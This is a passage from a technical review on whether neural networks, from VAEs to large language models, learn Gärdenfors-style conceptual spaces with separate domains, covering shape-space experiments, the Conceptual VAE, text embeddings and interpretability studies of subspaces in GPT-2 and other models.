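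They worried that a latent variable meant for shape would also record other domains, such as colour. To prevent this, they suggested training only on pictures that differ in shape, such as black shapes on a white background, or penalising any correlation between the learned variables and the dimensions of domains that are already defined.

The first remedy avoids much of the problem that Locatello and colleagues raised. If only shape varies, every latent variable belongs to shape, so mixing them does not bring in another domain. But then the researcher, not the network, has separated shape from colour. The second remedy could penalise good dimensions when domains are correlated. In pictures of fruit, long curved shapes are often yellow, so the penalty would discourage a dimension of curvature.

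The paper was a proposal without an experiment, and the project soon changed direction. Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018), in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, objected that the dimensions found by β-VAE and InfoGAN "cannot claim any psychological validity". They proposed to start from people's judgements instead:

1. Ask people how similar the pictures in a small set are.
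2. Use multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a space, with a point for each picture.
3. Train a network to predict those points from the pictures. Give it a second task on a much larger set, such as naming or rebuilding pictures, so that it does not just memorise the small set.

Multidimensional scaling needs new ratings to place a new picture in a space, but a trained network can place it without them. An early test, reported in *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2019), used the activations of a network already trained to classify photographs. A simple regression on these activations predicted about 39% of the variation in the pictures' positions in a four-dimensional space.

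*Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) then applied the method to shape alone. The target space came from 62 people's ratings of the visual similarity of 60 line drawings of everyday objects. Three to five dimensions gave a good balance between simplicity and accuracy. Aspect ratio, line curvature and orientation each matched a direction in the space, and visually coherent categories such as birds formed small convex regions that did not overlap. This is only weak support for convexity, because the 12 categories had about five drawings each.

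They compared a network that also learned to name sketches with one that also learned to rebuild them. The table gives R² in the four-dimensional space for drawings the networks had not seen. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the centre of the space scores 0.

| The network's other task | Mapping to shape space learned afterwards | Both learned together |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 0.52 | 0.58 |
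| Rebuilding the drawing | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Naming worked better in both cases. Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest that a network must keep much of a drawing's local detail to rebuild it, but needs mainly its overall form to name it. Consistent with this, the naming network gave similar codes to altered copies of one drawing, and the rebuilding network did not. These results count against the original idea of learning a human-like shape domain from unlabelled pictures, but not decisively, because the rebuilding network was an ordinary autoencoder rather than InfoGAN.

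The best score in any version was about 0.61, for a two-dimensional space, which Bechberger and Kühnberger call "clearly not good enough for practical applications". More ratings would probably help. Sanders and Nosofsky reached about 0.77 with 360 pictures of rocks and a more complex network. Morgenstern and colleagues built a 22-dimensional shape space without human ratings, using 109 standard computer-vision measurements of 25,000 animal silhouettes. Its predictions for new shapes had a correlation of 0.91 with people's similarity ratings. For silhouettes at least, well-chosen measurements seem largely able to replace human judgements in building the space.

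### The Conceptual VAE

*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) used words instead of similarity ratings. An ordinary VAE pulls its codes for all pictures towards the same prior. In the Conceptual VAE, the prior depends on the words that describe the picture, much as iVAE's prior depends on an auxiliary variable.

The model has one latent variable for each of four domains: colour, size, shape and position. It represents the meaning of each word, such as "blue" or "small", as a normal (Gaussian) distribution over its domain's latent variable, and learns the mean and variance. Shaikh and colleagues call these distributions "concepts", though in Gärdenfors's terms they are properties, and only a combination such as "small blue square" is a concept.

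Suppose a training picture has the labels green, medium, triangle and bottom. The encoder outputs a distribution for each latent variable, and the program calculates

penalty = KL(colour ‖ green) + KL(size ‖ medium) + KL(shape ‖ triangle) + KL(position ‖ bottom)

where "colour" is the encoder's distribution for the first latent variable, and so on. Training reduces this penalty together with the reconstruction error, adjusting the networks and the word distributions at the same time. The formula never compares the colour variable with "triangle", so it tells the network which variable is for colour. The researchers therefore supplied the domains, and the model did not discover them.

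The training data were 3,000 computer-generated pictures, with three words for each domain. Most words covered a range of values, so some "small" shapes were almost as large as some "medium" ones. Two spare latent variables could encode anything the words didn't cover. The table shows the learned mean for each word, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Domain | Lowest mean | Middle | Highest mean |
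|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | blue −0.77 (0.12) | green −0.08 (0.12) | red 0.83 (0.17) |
| Size | small −0.93 (0.22) | medium −0.20 (0.16) | large 0.56 (0.24) |
| Shape | triangle −0.49 (0.07) | circle 0.09 (0.08) | square 0.64 (0.09) |
| Position | bottom −0.81 (0.31) | centre 0.04 (0.19) | top 1.07 (0.40) |

The model names a colour by picking the word whose distribution is closest to the encoder's. If the encoder gives a picture a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15 on the colour variable, the divergence is about 0.3 nats from "red", 21 from "green" and 75 from "blue", so the model picks "red". On 300 test pictures, it got every colour and shape right, along with 99% of sizes and 97% of positions. Shaikh and colleagues note that the task is trivial for a modern vision network and used it to check that the learned distributions were usable.

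The order of the words is more interesting, because the labels do not encode that "medium" lies between "small" and "large", and the means started at random. In a second dataset with seven colour words, the model arranged them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green, which is the order of the hue circle, cut between green and blue. Other runs usually kept this order but cut the circle elsewhere. So although the researchers supplied the colour domain, the model learned from the pictures which colours are neighbours. But a single latent variable cannot represent the full circle, so the neighbouring colours on either side of the cut end up at opposite ends.

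The separation was not perfect. One spare variable contained some information about size, and some of the encoder's variances reflected words from other domains.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained the model on partly labelled pictures. For a missing word, they replaced the single distribution with an equal mixture of the distributions for all the words in that domain. The table shows the test accuracy.

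| Labels per picture | Training pictures | Colour | Size | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 12,000 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 92% |

The last model was harder to train and required extra weight on the labels it had. All three models received 12,000 labels in total, so the experiment shows that the labels can be spread over more pictures, but it doesn't show that fewer labels would be enough.

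The model is an incomplete version of Gärdenfors's theory in three ways. Its colour domain has only one dimension, hue, while saturation and brightness vary at random without labels. Its concepts are simple products of one property per domain, so they cannot represent the correlation between a banana's colour and its sweetness. And it cannot test convexity, because the region where a normal distribution exceeds a given height is always convex. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits, and say that supplying the domains in this way is unlikely to scale to realistic pictures.

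*From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper from the same group, uses the same four domains and adds a second model based on the mathematics of quantum theory. In this model, which the group simulated on an ordinary computer, entanglement can represent correlations between domains. They do not claim that the brain uses quantum processes.

### Why abstraction needs separate dimensions

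Before working on the Conceptual VAE, Stephen Clark helped develop a more general theory at DeepMind. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) treats a concept as a description with some features left out. "Cannonball", for example, might be black, round and heavy, with no value for position. Keeping only what two descriptions share gives a more general concept, so a black circle and a heavy circle give "circle".

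Leaving out a feature makes sense only if the feature has its own dimension or subspace. If a network stored hue plus size and hue minus size, deleting one of these numbers would not turn "small red thing" into "red thing", because the remaining number would still depend on both hue and size. Clark and colleagues therefore assume separable dimensions or subspaces, and expect β-VAE or a similar method to provide them. Their report is purely theoretical, and the results of Locatello and colleagues and of Zietlow and colleagues show that β-VAE cannot guarantee this separation.

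Even with perfectly separate dimensions, the theory needs a way to group values. Two pictures with the values 3.15 and 3.16 on a colour dimension are almost the same colour, but because the values differ, a generalisation that keeps only shared values would drop colour altogether. Clark and colleagues propose using sets of values instead of single numbers. One version allows any set, including "black or white" for swans, which accommodates Hernández-Conde's counterexample but no longer requires concepts to be convex.

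### Splitting embeddings of text into facets

Other researchers have tried to find conceptual spaces in text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or an entity, such as a film or an organisation. Programs learn embeddings from text so that entities with similar descriptions lie close together. In these embeddings, bananas are usually near other fruit but not near other yellow things. A single embedding space therefore represents overall similarity and has no separate domains.

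In 2015, Derrac and Schockaert developed a way to find meaningful directions in such a space. For each word in the descriptions, their program trains a linear classifier to separate entities whose descriptions contain it from those whose descriptions do not. If the classifier does well, the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes a candidate feature. The program then groups similar directions. An entity's position along a direction shows how strongly it has that feature, as on a quality dimension.

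This produces a list of dimensions but does not sort them into domains. In *Learning Conceptual Spaces with Disentangled Facets*, Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2019) tried to divide an embedding into facets, each with its own low-dimensional space. They found useful facets by using pretrained word embeddings to group features with related meanings. Their follow-up, *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces* (2020), concludes that the division seems feasible only with outside information of this kind. This agrees with the impossibility theorem for pictures, although the theorem does not directly cover this method.

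The 2020 paper tries a different approach, based on the observation that many features make sense only for some entities. How closely a film follows the book it is based on, for instance, is a meaningful question only for adaptations. The method has two stages:

1. Find the main features with a modified version of Derrac and Schockaert's method. Among organisations, one of these is "political".
2. Take only the entities that have a given main feature, and search for features again. Among political organisations, the program can find a direction for left-wing ones that no single flat boundary captured well in the full space.

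For films, a main feature based on the words "gore" and "gory" leads to narrower features, such as "bloody, zombie, massacre" and "killings, serial, maniac". The hierarchy gave more meaningful features than the original method, and two levels were enough for the datasets.

The paper uses "domain" to mean a group of entities that share a main feature, such as political organisations. In Gärdenfors's sense, a domain is a set of dimensions, such as colour, that applies to many kinds of thing. The method sorts entities by topic and then finds dimensions within each topic, but it does not check whether any of those dimensions are integral.

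In a third paper from the group, *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Learning Multi-Facet Entity Embeddings*, Alshaikh, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) try to give each entity several vectors, one for each facet. In principle, a banana could then be close to lemons in one space and to canaries in another.

### Measuring sweetness with a prototype

Large language models were trained on far more text than these older embeddings, and appear to contain more information about how things look and taste. The section on perceptual geometry discusses how far this information matches human perception. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) looked for an efficient way to turn this information into coordinates.

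One common method is to choose a few examples from each end of a dimension, such as sweet and unsweet foods, and take the direction between them. This is unreliable with few examples. If "banana" is the only sweet food, the direction may partly represent yellowness. Kumar and colleagues instead use a description of an ideal case:

sweetness of a banana = embedding of "food item banana" · embedding of "a very sweet food"

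The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This worked badly without further training because the models put descriptions and names in different parts of the space. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on a small dataset of examples that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated for 123 properties. For "long river", the examples included the Nile and the Amazon. The final version also learned from human rankings of rocks, smells and music, but not from the taste ratings used to test it.

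The main test used ratings of 590 foods on six dimensions. The program had to pick which of two foods was sweeter, saltier and so on. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3 8B, a small language model.

| Dimension | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 55.6 | 77.1 |
| Saltiness | 57.6 | 79.1 |
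| Sourness | 50.6 | 70.0 |
| Bitterness | 47.1 | 60.6 |
| Umami | 62.1 | 72.9 |
| Fattiness | 48.2 | 75.0 |

The fine-tuned model slightly outperformed the best model trained to compare foods in pairs, and comparing pairs is much slower when there are many foods. Larger models did not do consistently better. The sweetness scores had a correlation of 0.75 with people's average ratings, so they partly reflect how much foods differ in sweetness, not just their order. The model did worst on foods in the middle of the range. It scored coffee with sugar as far too sweet and cola as not sweet enough.

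With this method, Llama 3 8B compared objects correctly 75% of the time by size and 78% by height, but only 58% by mass.

These results are better evidence for separate dimensions than for a taste domain. Kumar and colleagues named the six tastes in advance and tested each on its own. They expect the six together to predict people's similarity judgements better than the original embeddings do, but they leave that test to future work. It would matter more for conceptual spaces, because a domain requires the right distances as well as the right dimensions.

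### Concepts as overlapping half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents a concept by its attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction in the model's embedding space and a threshold. Everything beyond the threshold has the attribute, so each attribute covers a half-space. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. "Bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and adding "can hunt" narrows it to birds of prey. Such regions are always convex, so convexity is an assumption of the method, as it is in the Conceptual VAE.

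Ordering concepts by inclusion gives a lattice, meaning that any two concepts have a most specific concept that includes both and a most general concept that both include. Xiong proves that a lattice exists once the thresholds determine which objects have which attributes. The evidence about language models is how well the directions recover the correct table of objects and attributes. The lattice's existence adds no evidence, because the proof works for any such table, even a random one.

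To test this, Xiong took five groups of words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and decided which words had them. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The first column gives the scores for predicting attributes, and the second gives those for predicting which concepts include which, judged against WordNet.

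| Group | Attributes | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes. All three models in the study predicted attributes better for the physical groups (animals, plants and food) than for the abstract ones. Xiong suggests that physical things have concrete attributes that people can perceive, such as shape and movement, while abstract ones depend more on the situation. Among Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger models were only slightly better on the physical groups but much better on the abstract ones.

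The gap is less clear for inclusion. Plants scored barely higher than cognition in Llama, and lower than both abstract groups in another model, Mistral 7B. GPT-4o's labels may also be less consistent for abstract attributes, which would lower the scores even if the models represented those attributes well.

Xiong also used the directions to combine concepts. The closest matches for what dogs and wolves have in common included "predator", "animal" and "canine", which make sense. For things that are both a horse and a zebra, the method returned "horse", "pony" and "stallion". These are close only to "horse", so the method did not find a true overlap in this case.

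### Who supplied the domains?

| Project | Source of the domains | What the network had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN proposal | Researchers, by choosing pictures that differ only in shape | The dimensions of shape (never tested) |
| Shape experiments | Researchers, by asking people about visual similarity | Where new drawings belong in people's shape space |
| Conceptual VAE | Researchers, by sorting the labels into four domains | Where each word lies in its domain |
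| Grounded abstractions | Assumed | Nothing, since the work is theoretical |
| Prototype embeddings | Researchers, by naming each dimension | How much of each quality a thing has |
| Lattice hypothesis | Labels from WordNet and GPT-4o | A direction for each attribute |
| Facets | Data, with help from a second set of word embeddings | Which features belong together |
| Hierarchy | Data, from the words in descriptions | Kinds of entity, and the features of each kind |

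Only the last two projects tried to find the grouping itself, and both worked with text. The hierarchy contained topics rather than domains. The facets come closest to Gärdenfors's idea, but they group features by related meaning rather than by whether people perceive them as integral.

The way labels occur together can help show which domain each belongs to, though the Conceptual VAE did not use this information. In its data, "red" and "green" never describe the same picture, but "red" and "square" often do. A program given all the words in one unsorted list could use this pattern to recover the four domains. Shaikh and colleagues suggest something similar, learning the classes of words from large amounts of text. This would be harder with ordinary language because words from the same domain can describe the same thing. For example, an apple can be "dark red", although "dark" and "red" both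 belong to colour.

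## Do trained language models keep different properties in separate subspaces?

The projects in the previous section aimed to build conceptual spaces, and most started with domains that people had chosen. Another approach is to look for domains inside a language model that has already been trained.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers in turn. Researchers call the values at a particular layer activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The model is trained only to predict the next token, so training doesn't require it to keep properties such as colour and size in separate subspaces.

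### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean any interpretable property that a network encodes, and they usually treat it as a direction in the space of activations. Ideally each neuron would respond to one feature, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

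For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent five colours if their directions are 72 degrees apart, in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To read off a colour, the network measures how far the point lies along that colour's direction, subtracts a threshold of 0.31, and sets negative results to zero. If only red is active, with a value of 1, the measurements are 1 for red, 0.31 for yellow and purple, and −0.81 for green and blue. After the threshold, only red is left, at 0.69.

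The scheme fails if two colours are active at once. When red and green are both active, each measures 0.19, while yellow, which lies between them, measures 0.62, so only yellow remains after the threshold. This does no harm for a surface of uniform colour, which is never red and green at the same time.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn to use superposition when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. The example suggests that which features are active together matters even more than how rarely each is active.

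### Why a dictionary lists values

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for undoing superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, almost all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

activation ≈ (value of feature 1) × (direction 1) + (value of feature 2) × (direction 2) + …

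Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The complete set of directions is called the dictionary.

The penalty affects which directions the dictionary contains. Suppose a model stores hue as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four evenly spaced directions are enough to reach any point on the circle, but a hue halfway between two neighbouring directions needs both at 0.71, a total of 1.41. If the dictionary instead has 12 evenly spaced directions, the nearest one alone captures at least 93% of any hue's squared length, with a value of at most 1. Training therefore favours many directions, each for a small range of hues. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) makes the general version of this argument.

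The result is a list with entries such as "red" and "orange". In Gärdenfors's terms these are properties, and the list omits the domain they belong to. The only sign that "red" goes with "orange" rather than with "square" is that directions from the same circle are often similar, as in the example, where neighbouring hues are only 30 degrees apart.

### Features that need more than one dimension

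Engels and colleagues used this similarity to look for features that a single direction cannot represent. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. They suggest that the latitude and longitude of places might be independent parts. Dog breeds would be parts that are never active together, if each breed had its own direction perpendicular to the others.

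A circle with many points is irreducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other whichever way the axes point. But four equally common points that form a square on the circle, such as the seasons, are reducible. When the square's sides are parallel to the axes, its four corners are the combinations of two independent choices.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes:

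- **The separability index** is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. A high value means that the parts stay dependent whichever way the axes point. (The name refers to statistics, and not to what people can judge separately.)
- **The mixture index** is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. For seven equally common days on a perfect circle it is 2/7, or 29%, since no line passes through more than two of them.

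They then grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and calculated both indices for each reconstruction. Of the 1,000 groups they examined in GPT-2, those for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, and each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

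Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

In the two larger models, researchers moved the activation for the starting day to a different day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the angle largely determined the answer. Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday, so the plane also represents times between days.

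GPT-2 has the circles too, but does no better than chance on the questions. So a neat structure in a model's activations does not show that the model can use it for a given task.

These circles are the clearest case so far of a quality dimension inside a language model. Like the hue circle, each is one quality dimension that takes up two dimensions of the network. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare, need more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method. Their test is also purely statistical, so if a model stored colour as three normally distributed coordinates, the test would split it into three features regardless of how people perceive it.

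### Grouping features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole subspaces directly, without a dictionary. They argue that superposition depends mainly on mutual exclusion. Features that are never active together can share a few dimensions with little loss, as the five colours did, but features that are often active together interfere unless their directions are perpendicular. A model should therefore put each group of mutually exclusive features in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

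Grouping features by mutual exclusion captures part of what a domain is. A uniform surface has one colour and one shape at a time, so "red" excludes "green" but can occur with "square". The last section suggested recovering domains from labels in much the same way. However, a domain can contain several sets of mutually exclusive alternatives. A surface has both a hue and a degree of saturation, for example. If a model had separate features for "red" and "vivid", they would belong to different groups because they can occur together, even though people perceive hue and saturation as integral. If its features were whole shades, such as pink and maroon, one group could cover the entire colour domain.

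Engels and colleagues also treat mutually exclusive properties differently from Huang and Hahn. Dog breeds exclude one another, so Engels and colleagues would count them as separate features if each breed had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Huang and Hahn would put the breeds in one group.

### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), relies on mutually exclusive features leaving most of their subspace empty. Suppose each object has one of three colours and one of two shapes. The colours are directions 120 degrees apart in a horizontal plane, and the two shapes point straight up and straight down. Each object's vector is the sum of its colour and shape directions, each scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1.

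Projected onto the horizontal plane, all the points lie on three lines. With 1,000 objects, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.0015 in that plane and about 0.001 along the vertical axis. If we divide the space wrongly, pairing one horizontal axis with the vertical one, the points fill an area and the average distance in that plane is about 0.026, so neighbours are roughly ten times closer under the right division.

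In GPT-2, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and collect its activations at one layer.
2. Rotate them with a matrix R, and cut the 768 rotated coordinates into 24 blocks of 32. Each block is a candidate subspace.
3. For each activation in a batch, and for each block separately, find the nearest neighbour among about 410,000 activations.
4. Adjust R slightly to reduce these distances, then repeat from step 2.
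5. After 20,000 adjustments, and every 8,000 after that, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their combined number of dimensions. Merge the most dependent pairs, and from then on look for neighbours in the merged block as a whole.
6. Stop when no pair is above a set threshold.

In symbols, training looks for the rotation that minimises

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n distance(h_n^(s), nearest other h^(s))

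where N is the number of activations and h_n^(s) is the part of activation n that lies in block s.

NDM is closely related to total correlation, which β-TCVAE penalises. The total correlation between blocks is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole, and closer neighbours generally mean lower entropy within a block, so reducing the distances tends to reduce the total correlation. Unlike β-TCVAE, NDM allows any amount of dependence inside a block, which a domain of several dimensions needs. But like all methods based on statistical independence, it has trouble separating domains that are strongly correlated, as colour and taste are in fruit, and step 5 may merge them.

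Huang and Hahn first tried NDM on a toy model for which they knew the right answer. The model had to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. In each example, each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. After training, the model had put the groups in two perpendicular subspaces. NDM started with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six that matched the groups almost perfectly. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close but not exact, because the rotation sometimes got stuck at an imperfect solution.

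The toy model also shows a limit to the hypothesis. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups were rarely active together, and their directions were no longer fully perpendicular. A language model may also be less likely to keep two domains in separate subspaces if it seldom uses both at once.

### The tests on GPT-2

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, but earlier researchers had worked out how it performs two small tasks. One is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to fill in the last two digits of a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17–, so that the war ends in a later year. Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the input, such as the starting year from 1732 to 1701, and copied the resulting activations into the original run, one subspace at a time. If a single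 subspace holds the starting year, only copying that subspace should change the answer.

In the test with years, copying one subspace of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. Copying the next most important subspace lowered it by 5.4 points, and copying any of the other 11 lowered it by less than 2.

They summarised each result with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. The table gives the average over five tests, each scored in three ways to allow for differences in the size and variance of subspaces.

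| How the space is divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Groups of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (two orderings) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| The model's original coordinates | 0.21 |
| A random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn chose the settings for NDM by their scores on these same tests, which favours the method. But they chose the settings for the autoencoder features the same way, and 22 of the 24 settings they tried for NDM beat the best of the 13 for the features. The choice of text mattered more. When they collected activations from a different set of web pages, NDM's best score was 0.61. NDM has a clear overall advantage, although the autoencoder features beat it on some measures in two of the five tests.

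A high Gini coefficient shows that few subspaces affect a piece of information, but those subspaces may also affect other information. Before the adjustment for size, one large subspace that held everything would also have a high coefficient.

### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation and looked for other texts whose activations in that subspace pointed in nearly the same direction. For the "a" in "under a different licence", from a passage that mentions a copyrighted work, the matches in one subspace were other cases of "a". In another they were words that followed "under", in a third they were words at about the same position in a text, and in a fourth they were texts about licences and permission. Each subspace usually encoded the same kind of information for other words too.

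The table describes all 11 subspaces they found after GPT-2's fifth layer.

| Content | Subspaces | Dimensions in total |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens, mostly the current one | 5 | 512 |
| Whether a word repeats | 1 | 64 |
| The previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

None of these is a perceptual domain. Position in the text comes closest to a quality dimension, since it runs from low to high, but it is a property of the token, not of anything the text describes. The others are more like variables in a program that predicts words.

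Mutual exclusion may explain this. A red surface can't also be green, but it can be square. In text, the current token can be only one word, so "red" excludes "square" as well as "green". This could lead the method to put all words in one group, and whatever GPT-2 encodes about colour would then lie somewhere inside the large subspaces for the current token.

NDM's blocks in GPT-2 started at 32 dimensions and could only grow, so none could be as small as human colour space, which has three. Huang and Hahn think that models probably have much smaller subspaces for variables with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, and that more computing power would help to find them. They also mention that the method assumes perpendicular subspaces, which real models may not have.

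Huang and Hahn tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with texts that contradict what the models learned in training. One text claims that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks which prize he won. Qwen followed the text and answered "Literature" about 60% of the time. They then ran the model on a version that replaced Planck with an invented person, about whom it could have learned nothing. When they copied the activations of one 256-dimensional subspace from this run into the original run, Qwen followed the text every time. They also tried a version that instead removed the link to the false claim. Copying the same subspace from that version had almost no effect, but copying a different subspace of 64 dimensions did have an effect. The results for Gemma were similar.

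This result is stronger evidence of separation than the Gini coefficients because it shows what each subspace leaves unchanged. But the separation is between two sources of an answer, the text and the model's training, and again not between qualities of things. Nobody knows the full mechanism in these models either, so the subspaces may carry signals that help route the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

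Newer methods, including *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), also use subspaces as their basic unit. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. This suits features that apply only to some things, as does the hierarchy in the last section. It could be a disadvantage for a domain such as colour, which might vary along one direction in the region for fruit and another in the region for cars, just as floor hue and wall hue can vary along different directions in Shapes3D.

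### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Other experiments start with named attributes and test whether a researcher can change one without changing the others. Jing Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes, such as country, language and continent for cities, or colour, size and texture for physical objects.

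To test a subspace for "continent", a program runs the model on a sentence about Paris and replaces the activations in that subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. It then calculates two scores:

- **Cause** is how often the target attribute changes as it should. The model should now put Paris in Asia.
- **Isolation** is how often the other attributes stay the same. People in Paris should still speak French.

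The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on things and on prompts the method had not seen.

| Method | New things | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the activations | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace trained to change the target attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and keep the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

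The baseline for these averages is about 50, because a method that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and about 100 on isolation. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, even though a classifier trained on labels had selected its features. The best method, which used 4% of the dimensions, needed the correct answers for every attribute during training. Huang and colleagues relate the weak results without supervision to Locatello and colleagues' finding about unlabelled pictures.

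No method could separate certain pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude, although language and continent were separable. The two failures probably have different causes. A country largely determines its language, so the two are like redness and sweetness in fruit, which are strongly correlated domains. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, and Engels and colleagues gave them as an example of statistically independent parts. But no place has one without the other, so they look like dimensions of a single domain, location. Alternatively, the model may fail to distinguish them because both take the same kind of number as an answer.

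NDM probably would not solve the first problem. Huang and Hahn did not use RAVEL as intended because attributes such as country and continent have high mutual information. They reasoned that a model may not have separate subspaces for these attributes, and that if it did, step 5 might merge those subspaces.

Separation in Llama2-7B also depended on the layer. For the best "country" subspace, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who examined only an early layer would conclude that the model mixes attributes that it separates in later layers.

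*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL. This test learns which features to copy from one city to another so that the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

### Separate storage without separate control

RAVEL measures control by changing activations and observing the model's answers. The disentanglement scores in earlier sections measure only how well a program can read factors from a representation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of test to the same features to find out whether good reading scores predict good control.

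They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each with labels for four "concepts", a word they use loosely:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- subject matter (news, science, fantasy or other)

The researchers generated the sentences themselves, so they could set how strongly two labels were correlated, for example by making most of the scientific sentences positive. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. For comparison, they trained probes, which learn each label directly.

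The autoencoders did well on most of the scores for reading concepts from their features. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high, so most features tracked a single concept and simple programs could recover every concept. Completeness was low because a program usually needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could, which fits a dictionary's tendency to split a domain into many directions.

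Correlated training data did less harm here than it did to VAEs. Probes matched the labels best until the correlation reached about 0.9. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept the same accuracy even when two labels always occurred together, which agrees with the theorems about pairs of pictures.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they took the feature that correlated best with it and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They used a probe on the final layer to measure how much this changed every value of every concept. They expected that steering might be too weak, since each concept was spread over several features, but not that it would change other concepts, since each feature tracked only one.

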